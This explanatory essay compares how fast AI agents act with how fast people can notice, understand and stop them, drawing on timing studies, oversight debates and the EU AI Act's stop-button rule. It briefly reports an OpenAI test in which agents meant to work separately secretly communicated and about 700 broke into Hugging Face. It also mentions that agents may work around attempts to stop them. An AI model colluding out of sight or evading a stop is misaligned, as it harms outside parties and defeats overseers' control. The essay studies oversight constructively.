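# How fast AI agents act compared with how fast people can monitor them

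## What it means for an agent to be faster than its supervisor

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, choosing each action based on the result of the last. Coding agents write software by reading and editing files and running commands. Computer-use agents operate a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard actions, including in a web browser. Companies that deploy these agents usually rely, as one safeguard, on a person who watches the agent, or at least could, and stops it when it does something wrong. A common objection is that AI acts faster than people can supervise it. This objection is easy to understand for trading software, which can place an order before a person has registered that the price moved. It is harder to assess for an agent that spends several seconds on each click. "Faster" can refer to several quantities, and a supervisor can sometimes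 stop an agent in time without matching its pace.

### The agent loop

An agent works in steps. At the start of each step, the software around the model, called the harness, gives the model its context: the person's instruction, the record of earlier steps and the latest result. The model processes that text and then generates its own, one token at a time. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The model's output usually contains some reasoning and ends in a request to a tool, such as a shell command, a web search or a click at a given point on the screen. The harness passes the request on, the tool runs, and the result joins the context for the next step. *SPORK* (2026), a paper about making agents faster, describes this as the dominant design. The model generates nothing while the tool runs.

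An action is one operation outside the model, such as a click or a command. The step time is the number of seconds from one action to the next, including the model's reasoning and the tool's response. A turn is all the work from a person's instruction until the agent stops, finishes or is interrupted.

The step time follows from the sequence of events. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models an agent's running time as the delay before the first token, plus the time to generate the rest of the output, plus the time the tools take. For a single step with one tool call, that comes to

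step time = φ + o/ρ + ℓ

where φ is the delay to the first token in seconds, o is the number of tokens the model generates, ρ is its speed in tokens per second and ℓ is the tool's delay. To take invented figures, a delay of 1 second, 300 tokens at 100 tokens a second and a tool that responds in 1 second give a step time of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 seconds.

Which of these terms is largest depends on the work. Across the benchmarks in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71 to 98% of the running time. In *SPORK*, the tools' share ranged from 16% on tasks with simulated company databases to 37% on tasks that required searching and reading the web. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) reports 13 to 48% for the tools and up to 9% for the harness.

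Published measurements disagree about where desktop agents' time goes. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), planning and reflection, both calls to a model, took 76 to 96% of one agent's time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports nearly the reverse for another agent: the isolated virtual desktop it worked in accounted for over 70% of the time. The agents and setups differed, so the gap probably reflects how engineers built each system more than it reflects desktop work in general.

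Tool times also vary widely within a single job. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed the tools of coding agents and found that reading or editing a file took under half a second, a shell command averaged 4 to 6 seconds, and a call that started a second agent to handle part of the job averaged about 18 seconds. In *SPORK*'s web tasks, the median tool call took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. A person watching such an agent therefore sees bursts of quick file edits and then a long wait, which an average step time doesn't show. The supervisor is most likely to fall behind during the bursts and can use the waits to catch up.

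### Four meanings of speed

Agents look most overwhelming when measured by text per second. At 100 tokens a second, a model produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. Much of this output is reasoning or file contents, and it changes nothing outside the model until the agent acts on it. A supervisor who wants to prevent damage can ignore much of it, as long as the rest is enough to judge the action.

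Actions per minute is closer to what matters for stopping an agent. It is 60 divided by the step time in seconds, so an agent that takes 5 seconds per step performs 12 actions a minute. Measured step times differ considerably between kinds of agent and task. Counting actions also gives them all equal weight, although one shell command may list the files in a folder and the next may start a script that changes thousands of them. An agent that takes few actions per minute can therefore still make many changes.

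Running several agents at once multiplies the number of actions per minute without making any single agent faster. Ten agents that each take 5 seconds per step perform 120 actions a minute, and a person who could follow any one of them cannot read everything all ten do. The number of agents can also grow without the supervisor deciding to add any, because some agents start others, as the coding agents in *AgentCgroup* did.

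An agent's daily output depends little on how quickly it reacts. An agent that works slowly through the night can finish more work by morning than its supervisor can check by evening. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) outgrew the reviewers' capacity. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month. Automated review replaced some human review, and the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly over the period, so the code did not get worse by that measure.

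When reviewers have too few working hours to check what agents do, a company can hire more reviewers or give the ones it has more time. Neither does much to help a person who has four seconds to stop a command. Much of the confusion about whether people can "keep up" with AI comes from using evidence about one of these problems to draw conclusions about the other.

### How fast people react, read and take over

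A person can't intervene faster than their reaction time allows. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) measured how quickly 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 pressed a mouse button after a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Other large studies have reported means from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues attribute part of that spread to timing errors in computer equipment.

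Adding even a small decision more than doubles the figure. In *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues asked 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers to press one button for a blue P and another for an orange P or an F of either colour. The average response took 550 milliseconds, and 93.5% of responses were correct. A person could make nine such choices between two actions of an agent with a 5-second step time, so the agent is slow by this measure. But the volunteers knew that a letter would appear within a couple of seconds and knew exactly how to respond. Someone who supervises an agent may wait an hour for a problem whose form is unknown in advance, and their attention tends to fade as they wait.

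Understanding takes much longer than reacting, and reading is the part of understanding that psychologists have measured best. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. The widely quoted older figure of 300 is too high for an average. The model that generates 4,500 words a minute is about 19 times as fast as an average reader. Brysbaert cites earlier work showing that nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, so practice does not close the gap.

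Some older tests in Brysbaert's review are closer to a supervisor's job than ordinary reading is, because students had to find the word in each paragraph that spoiled its sense. They read easy passages at about 309 words a minute. With college-level passages, first-year students read 212 words a minute on one test, and students on another read 154 in 1928 and 130 in 1978. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected, fairly for a reading test, that the harder tests mixed up reading speed with the difficulty of noticing the error, but a person who checks an agent's work has to read and notice errors at the same time.

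Code takes even longer to review. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had recorded their own review times and defects. Reviews at 200 lines an hour (one line every 18 seconds) or slower found more than half of the defects in the code. The pace of review still mattered after accounting for the developers' ability.

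Other evidence agrees that haste is costly, though much of it has flaws:

- *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises an inspection study in which the error detection rate fell from 3.7% at 150 lines an hour to 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750.
- At one organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues inspecting at a little over 200 found 68%. Speed was not the only difference there, since a colleague brings fresh eyes.
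- AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* draws on 2,500 reviews at the technology company Cisco and sets a more generous ceiling of 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000, it concludes, the reviewer is probably not looking at the code at all. The figures come from the firm that sold Cisco its review software.

These rates predate AI-written code, which reviewers might treat differently. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, but scanned them no more closely. The experiment gives no reason to expect people to review AI-written code faster than human-written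 code.

Research on car automation comes closest to measuring the whole sequence, from noticing a problem to acting on it. Drivers of partly automated cars have to take back control when the system reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all of them in simulators. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72. Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment responded one second faster. An audible alarm cut the time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one, although that comparison rests on at most five studies.

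Part of the spread reflects how much time people thought they had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and across the studies a larger time budget lengthened the response by 1.35 seconds. In non-urgent simulator trials described in the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), individual drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to take over. The researchers advised designers to plan for the range of times and not only the average. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) explain in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget that suits the average driver is too short for a sizeable minority.

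Drivers' takeover times probably underestimate how long a person supervising an agent would need to respond. In most of the experiments an alarm alerted the driver, whereas many bad actions by an agent set off no alarm. Zhang and colleagues also measured only the time until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, which doesn't show how well the driver understood the road.

### The intervention test

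A person can prevent a harm only if the time to notice, understand, decide and stop is shorter than the intervention window. The window is the time between the first visible sign of a bad action and the moment its harm can no longer be undone. In symbols, the condition is

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(stop) < W

with W for the window. The four parts resemble the ones that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use to describe human oversight in general, where overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They also note that the delay between a warning sign and the failure it foreshadows limits what an overseer can do in time.

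In an invented example, an agent tidying a project's documentation opens a file of passwords. The supervisor needs 2 seconds to notice, 8 to read what the agent is doing, 3 to decide that it is wrong and 1 to press the stop button, for a total of 14 seconds. At Brysbaert's average rate, 8 seconds is enough to read about 32 words, so the supervisor has time for only a short explanation. The agent acts every 5 seconds, so it completes two more actions, at 5 and 10 seconds, and is stopped one second before the third. If it posts the passwords on a public page in either of those two actions, the supervisor is too late, but the supervisor would prevent the posting if it were the third action.

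The outcome depends on what the agent's actions do as much as on its step time. With a step time of 20 seconds, the agent would have completed no further actions before the stop, and with 1.5 seconds it would have completed nine. If the agent had moved the file to a folder from which anyone could restore it within ten minutes, the window would have been ten minutes long and the two extra actions would have been harmless. If the first visible sign had been the posting itself, and nobody could retract it, the window would have been zero and no supervisor could have passed the test, however slow the agent.

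The supervisor's response time varies too. A supervisor who needs 14 seconds on average will sometimes need 20, and will then be too late to use a 15-second window. People hurry when time is short, as the driving studies show, but hurried takeovers tend to be worse. The stop control can also add delay, for instance if it blocks the next action but doesn't end a command already running.

The supervisor can also fall behind. Suppose the supervisor spends 8 seconds reading about each action, as a careful one might, while the agent takes a new action every 5 seconds. The supervisor falls 3 seconds further behind with each action and is a full minute late after 20. That minute adds to the time to notice, so the 14 seconds in the example become well over a minute. The supervisor can avoid the backlog only by skimming or by choosing which actions to read, at the risk of missing the one that mattered.

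### Before, during and after

The test applies differently at each of the three points where a person can supervise an agent. For approval beforehand, an approval prompt halts the agent until a person allows or refuses an action. Because the action has not run yet, the person can take as long as they like, and the agent's speed poses no danger for that action. But approval slows the agent: if the supervisor in the example spends 8 seconds reading and 3 deciding on every action, each 5-second step takes 16 seconds, and the agent drops from 12 actions a minute to fewer than 4. Approval can still fail if the person misjudges the request or allows it without reading it, but a supervisor who takes too little time does so by choice.

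Live monitoring means that a person watches the agent while it works and can stop it before it finishes. The agent does not wait, so the full intervention test applies. Gaube and colleagues call the corresponding layer of their framework real-time oversight, in which people halt, change or override single outputs before harm occurs. Critics who say that AI is too fast for people to supervise usually mean this arrangement.

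Review after the turn ends can prevent a harm only if there is still time to stop it, as when a coding agent submits its work as a pull request, which has no effect until somebody merges it. A pull request is in practice an approval prompt for a large batch of actions. If the agent has already sent an email or changed a live database, the reviewer can only repair some of the damage and make a repeat less likely. Gaube and colleagues treat this longer-term work as a separate layer, in which overseers look at results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

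Reviewers at this stage don't have to respond within seconds, but there can still be more work than they can review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and measured what share had at least one formal review by a person other than the author. For people who run fleets of agents, that share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

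## The main views on whether people can keep up

The worry that machines may act too fast for people to control is much older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that because people act slowly, "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". His example was a driver who reacts too late to stop the car before it hits a wall.

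The rest of the article is more about understanding machines than reacting to them quickly. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. He compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who can't stand up without a sense of where their limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch may not know when to use it.

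In another of Wiener's examples, which involves no great speed, a factory programmed for maximum output makes bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Unlike the driver, who takes too long to brake, the owner fails the intervention test by taking too long to notice the problem. Wiener added that if an action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can interfere once it has begun, the people who start it had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really want.

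People who write about agents today are similarly divided. Some think agents are already too fast or too numerous for people to monitor, and others think people's attention runs out first. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that supervisors don't need to follow everything an agent does. The timing evidence also supports the more relaxed view that one person can still monitor one agent.

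### Agents already outrun supervision

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that meaningful oversight requires people who can monitor agents in real time and override them when necessary. They consider this difficult when agents operate at "superhuman speed and scale", especially when several agents and their subagents interact. Supervisors also have a limited understanding of how agents reach their decisions, and close supervision takes away some of the independence that makes an agent worth using.

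The usual emergency measures may not help either. A kill switch shuts a system down when a certain event occurs, so somebody has to specify that event in advance, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may do something nobody thought to list. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but that may not be possible if the agent has done something irreversible.

These two objections would also apply to a slow agent. Gardhouse and colleagues use the phrase "superhuman speed" but don't report how long an agent takes per step, so their argument about scale and irreversibility is stronger than their argument about the speed of a single agent.

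In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from supervisors to courts. They write that when agents from different organisations cause harm together, courts settle responsibility slowly and after the fact, if at all. They want the law to operate "at the speed at which agents act". Under their proposal, a registry would tie every agent to a legally responsible person or company, and software would check each act against machine-readable legal terms as the agent runs. Their main concern is liability, and the slowness of courts is little evidence of whether a person monitoring an agent could have stopped it.

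Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents and used to argue for keeping a human in the loop, now thinks the largest group of agents people can supervise is "perhaps fewer than ten" (Davenport, 2026, *It's the Agents, Stupid!*). He argues that no person or team can keep track of what a larger group is doing, and that the law should ban large swarms. Earlier in the year, he said that agents work so much faster than people that human review, where it happens, is "very cursory" (quoted in Shimabukuro, 2026).

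Davenport's best-known example is an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate and exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, adds that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. The episode is good evidence that people can lose track of a swarm, but weak evidence for a limit of ten agents, since the swarm was 120 times that size and Davenport offers the number as a judgement, not a measurement.

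### One agent is slow enough to watch

The timing studies support a less alarming view, at least for a single agent, which typically spends seconds on each action. On this view, the claim that AI acts faster than people can supervise is true of trading software and of recommender systems, which choose content for very large numbers of people at once, and it may become true of future agents. But it poorly describes an agent filling in a web form one click at a time.

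Usage data give this view some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so the person usually got control back within a minute without having to intervene. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on the company's public API appeared to be irreversible, which suggests that a supervisor who is a few actions late can often still repair the damage. When users interrupted Claude Code, 17% of the time it was because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive. Some of these users evidently wanted a faster agent, although the category also includes agents that did too much.

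These figures have limits. An average reader reads about 180 words in 45 seconds, which may be enough to follow a list of commands but not the code they changed. Even at 0.8%, there are 8,000 irreversible actions in every million. Claude itself classified the actions one at a time, so the study could miss harm that builds up over several steps that are each easy to undo.

The relaxed reading also applies only to one attentive person monitoring one agent, so someone who accepts it can still agree with Davenport about swarms.

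### Attention and understanding fail first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the main weakness of human supervision is that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the skills people need to supervise agents get worse as they use the agents.

Monitoring an agent is hard partly because the person using it is trying to get their own work done while judging whether the agent's steps are safe. When the agent repeatedly asks for approval, the person gradually stops paying close attention to the requests. This is called approval fatigue. Automation bias makes people accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong, and anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. Even experienced developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. They treat the agent's plan as a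 faithful account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The other part is a slower loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this is happening with agents, and that training could make it worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads fluently, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make problems harder for the next supervisor to notice.

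If this is right, slowing agents down would help less than expected, because extra time doesn't help a person who has stopped reading. But Mitchell and colleagues also write that agents produce intermediate output faster than users can meaningfully review it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) likewise warn that a small mistake can cascade because agents move fast and act across many systems.

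In practice, the views differ in the remedies they recommend. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, rotation between tasks, and practice at doing the work without AI. They would have supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and would plant known errors in the agent's output to check that supervisors are still reading it. They also favour reviewing related actions in one batch and having software check whatever needs no human judgement.

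Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results, but authorising an agent's actions requires them to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely study them closely, and that no interface alone can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

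Their evidence is suggestive but indirect. It includes decades of research on other kinds of automation, developers' reports of their own boredom, and a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it shows how often a person supervising an agent misses a harmful action, which an experiment could measure directly.

### Supervisors only need to be able to intervene

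Anthropic draws a more optimistic conclusion from its usage data. It argues that effective oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters" and doesn't require a person to approve every action.

The main evidence is a change in users' habits. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions, which suggests that they hadn't simply stopped caring. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a move from approving actions beforehand to monitoring them live.

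The agent also sometimes stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Like an approval prompt, this pause removes the time pressure on the supervisor, as long as the agent asks when it should.

Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action. It expects such a rule to create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Mitchell and colleagues would presumably agree about the friction, given what they write about approval fatigue.

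This position is attractive because it makes most of an agent's speed irrelevant. If nearly all of the agent's actions are harmless or easy to undo, the supervisor only has to act in time on the few that aren't. But the supervisor has to recognise those few, and this is the problem Wiener described, in which the switch works but the operator doesn't know when to use it. The interruption figures can't show whether people manage this. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Preventing harm isn't listed among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions users let through.

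Another reason for caution is that Anthropic sells the agent and would benefit from lighter rules. The company also acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, so the same habits may develop more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

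### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already contains a version of the idea that people must be able to intervene, but it applies only to high-risk systems. These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. Many agents fall outside this category. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. Its entry for coding agents lists the Act's transparency duties but no high-risk status.

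The company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As Gardhouse and colleagues and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) set out, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain alert to automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
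- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act qualifies this list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". The list doesn't set a time within which a person must be able to respond, or require a person to approve each action. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* describes Article 14 as a capability standard, under which a human must be able to override the system but need not be present. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the article does not clearly require that organisation to implement the provider's oversight measures.

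None of this applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but in June 2026 the EU gave final approval to a delay in the obligations for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the article will give people real control over agents, because they think it naively assumes that people can make sense of an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting the agent or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Under the intervention test, a button shortens only the time to stop, so a supervisor who notices or understands the problem too late would lack real control even with a working button.

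Perez reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that stopping a system is an institutional practice as well as a technical feature. Somebody needs the authority to stop it, evidence that justifies doing so, and a clear idea of when it may start again. Control over an agent is divided among many parties, so stopping it in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. A capable agent may also work around the attempt to stop it.

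Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm from AI under rules fixed in advance. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for economic and societal harm. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI in general, because stops that prevent harm are unlikely to produce incident reports.

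People failed to press the simplest stop button in Perez's article for reasons unrelated to speed. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The danger was visible, the escalator was slow and the marked stop button worked, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. The riders were bystanders with no assigned duty, unlike the trained overseers that the AI Act envisages.

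However, Article 14 may require more than a stop button, because it requires oversight to be effective. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough, the provider must also design the system for anticipatory oversight, which begins before the agent acts. How much Article 14 requires of a provider would then depend partly on how well people can react to agents in practice.

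### The questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

1. **How fast do computer-use agents work?** If each action takes several seconds, one person can plausibly watch one agent. If actions follow each other within a fraction of a second, live monitoring is hopeless even for an attentive person.
2. **How fast do coding agents work?** They can run for long periods between instructions, so an agent that is easy to follow for a minute may still be impossible to follow for an afternoon.
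3. **How many agents can one person follow?** Davenport's limit of about ten could be too low for agents that rarely need help, or much too high for agents that need close attention.
4. **Do people catch a bad action when they have time to look?** If they often miss it, Mitchell and colleagues are right that attention is the tighter limit, and slower agents would not be much safer.
5. **How quickly do agents' mistakes become irreversible?** Anthropic's standard works only where the intervention window is longer than the supervisor's response. A low share of irreversible actions is reassuring only if the supervisor can see those actions coming.
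6. **What happens when machines clearly do outpace people?** Trading and recommender systems have run at machine speed for years, and their history may show which forms of human control survive there and whether agents resemble them.
7. **How much faster could agents become?** The case for watching a single agent rests on current step times, and it would weaken if better hardware or software cut them from seconds to milliseconds.

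## How fast computer-use agents work

Most computer-use agents work from screenshots, taking a new one after each click or keystroke. Benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with automatic scoring, usually measure whether an agent succeeds. Detailed studies of how long agents take began to appear in 2025.

### The first timing study

*OSWorld-Human* timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications. Agent S2 needed 50 steps and over 40 minutes to create a user account with access to a single folder, or about 48 seconds a step. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long on the same task. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which the researchers estimated would take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds.

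Model calls for planning and checking caused most of the delay, while mouse and keyboard actions took 1.6% of Agent S2's time. GTA1 generated several candidate plans at every step and used another model to choose between them, and these two stages took 97% of its time. Late steps in a task could take three times as long as early ones, because each prompt contained the history of all earlier steps.

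Mistakes added more time. When GTA1 had to make Bing the default search engine, its planning model correctly chose to click in the settings page, but the model that turned plans into screen coordinates kept returning coordinates in the tab bar. One run of about 18 such steps lasted 27 minutes, which would have given a supervisor ample time to step in. But the agents relied on GPT-4.1 and o3, which newer models have long since overtaken, so these timings are now mainly of historical interest.

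### Step times in 2026

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) tested 56 combinations of model and settings on identical virtual machines, using 50 representative OSWorld tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 86 seconds. Both solved most of the tasks.

Gemini 3 Flash, an older and weaker model in the same study, averaged 492 seconds and 56 steps per task at its low reasoning setting (8.8 seconds a step), and 268 seconds and 32.5 steps at medium (8.2 seconds a step). On typical systems, 2 to 3 seconds pass between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot, so a step would take at least that long even if the model answered instantly. Engineers can shorten this delay, which exists partly to give applications time to respond.

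Agents that operate phones have similar step times. *PastForward* (2026) measured an agent whose model ran on the phone itself, a Galaxy S26 Ultra, across 17 tasks. The average step took 11.1 seconds, 8.6 of them spent running the model. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) collects earlier measurements, including averages of 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step for agents with small models of around 8 billion parameters.

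The last column of the table applies the intervention test. It shows how many more actions each agent would complete before a supervisor could stop it, if the supervisor needs 14 seconds in total, as in the password file example, and the agent takes one action per step.

| Agent | Seconds per step | Further actions in 14 seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, desktop, one 50-step task | about 48 | 0 | *OSWorld-Human* |
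| Model running on a phone | 11.1 | 1 | *PastForward* |
| Gemini 3 Flash, desktop | 8.2–8.8 | 1 | Aggarwal and colleagues |
| V-Droid, phone | 4.3 | 3 | *GUI-JEPA* |
| Small models, phone | 2.6–10.6 | 1–5 | *GUI-JEPA* |

People usually work faster than this. In *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long tasks on computers and phones, people averaged 67.5 steps in 201 seconds, or about 3 seconds a step. Their pace ranged from 1.8 seconds a step on macOS to 4.5 on Android. In *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025), people using unfamiliar business software took about 1.9 seconds a step on simple tasks and 3.6 on complex ones. An agent that needs 8 or 9 seconds a step takes two to five times as long.

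The gap can disappear when people have to stop and think. Shen and colleagues cite reference figures of 15 steps and a median of 112 seconds for the original OSWorld tasks, or about 7.5 seconds a step. Watching a desktop agent at that pace is tedious, but most people could keep up with the clicks.

### Slow tasks and slow clicks

The total time for a task is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step, so an agent can be slow because it takes many steps, because each step is slow, or both. Only slow steps give a supervisor more time to catch a particular click.

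Moving Gemini 3 Flash from the low to the medium reasoning setting cut its task time by almost half but barely changed its step time. At the low setting, it wasted steps on actions that kept failing, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet through key combinations. Someone monitoring it at the low setting would have had to watch for nearly four minutes longer, with almost no extra time to react to each action.

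Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, offer a comparison on much smaller jobs. They built 2,910 web tasks around single parts of an interface, such as a slider, a date picker or a table with filters. A person did each task twice and the researchers kept the shorter attempt, which averaged 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds. On the tasks they solved, the agents took far longer:

- The fastest set-up, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered labels on the parts of the screen, took 14.2 seconds where the person took 3.9, or 3.7 times as long.
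- The slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, took 71.8 seconds, or 21.5 times as long.
- Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on a harder set of 912 tasks, averaged 67.4 seconds against the person's 7.1.

The models were slow for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini solved 74.7% of the tasks, and 64% in no more steps than the person took, so most of its delay came from slower steps. GPT-5 mini took 3.6 times as many steps as the person on average. Dividing 21.5 by 3.6 suggests that its steps also took about six times as long, although averages of ratios don't divide exactly.

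Cristescu and colleagues found that five other agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people. *OSWorld-Human* reports a higher range of 2.7 to 4.3, but it divides a success rate by an efficiency score that also penalises failed tasks, so its figures don't measure the number of steps alone.

On long jobs, however, agents are faster than people. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) consists of 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Taking one action at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 steps per workflow, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on a selection of these workflows, it earned 75% of the available credit and averaged 914 seconds (about 15 minutes), roughly a sixth of the human time. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different selections of tasks and Astra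 left some of the work undone or wrong, but the gap is large.

A supervisor might follow every click in those 15 minutes and still be unable to tell whether the work is right. In one *OSWorld 2.0* workflow, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading a reimbursement policy, finding receipts in an inbox, matching them to bank charges and filling in a form. One receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The supervisor can see the agent type a number into the form, but has to read the receipt to know whether it's correct. Checking the whole claim this way means repeating much of the agent's reading, and a person who needs over an hour to do the job is unlikely to check it properly in 15 minutes.

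### When the screen changes first

Agents are slow enough that the screen often changes before they act. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested this with simple tasks, such as clicking a moving balloon or a notification that soon disappears. One agent succeeded 96% of the time when it could take as long as it needed to respond, and 29% of the time when the chance could pass while it was thinking. An agent built on the successor to Agent S2 never succeeded when the deadline was 8 seconds. A person, who can make a simple choice in about half a second, would find most of these tasks easy.

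The balloon moved at only 4 to 16 pixels a second in these trials, but the agent always missed when it aimed at the position in its original screenshot. It always hit the balloon when the researchers updated the position just before the click, although the model took just as long to respond. The agent had correctly decided to click the balloon and missed only because its coordinates were out of date.

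The same problem occurs in more realistic settings. In a hotel-booking task from *OSWorld 2.0*, a promotional pop-up drifts around the page, and agents click where its close button used to be. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) describes an agent that correctly chose a cyan square in a colour-matching game, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The click would have landed on an orange square, but a separate monitoring program discarded it.

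These results support the view that agents are slower than people, but they also give less reason to assume that slow agents are easy to supervise. A slow agent may click after the page has changed, and its stated reasoning won't reveal the error. For example, a supervisor who reads "click the close button" will reasonably approve. If a "confirm purchase" button has since moved into that position, the supervisor will see no sign of the error until the agent has made the purchase.

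### Staying attentive between clicks

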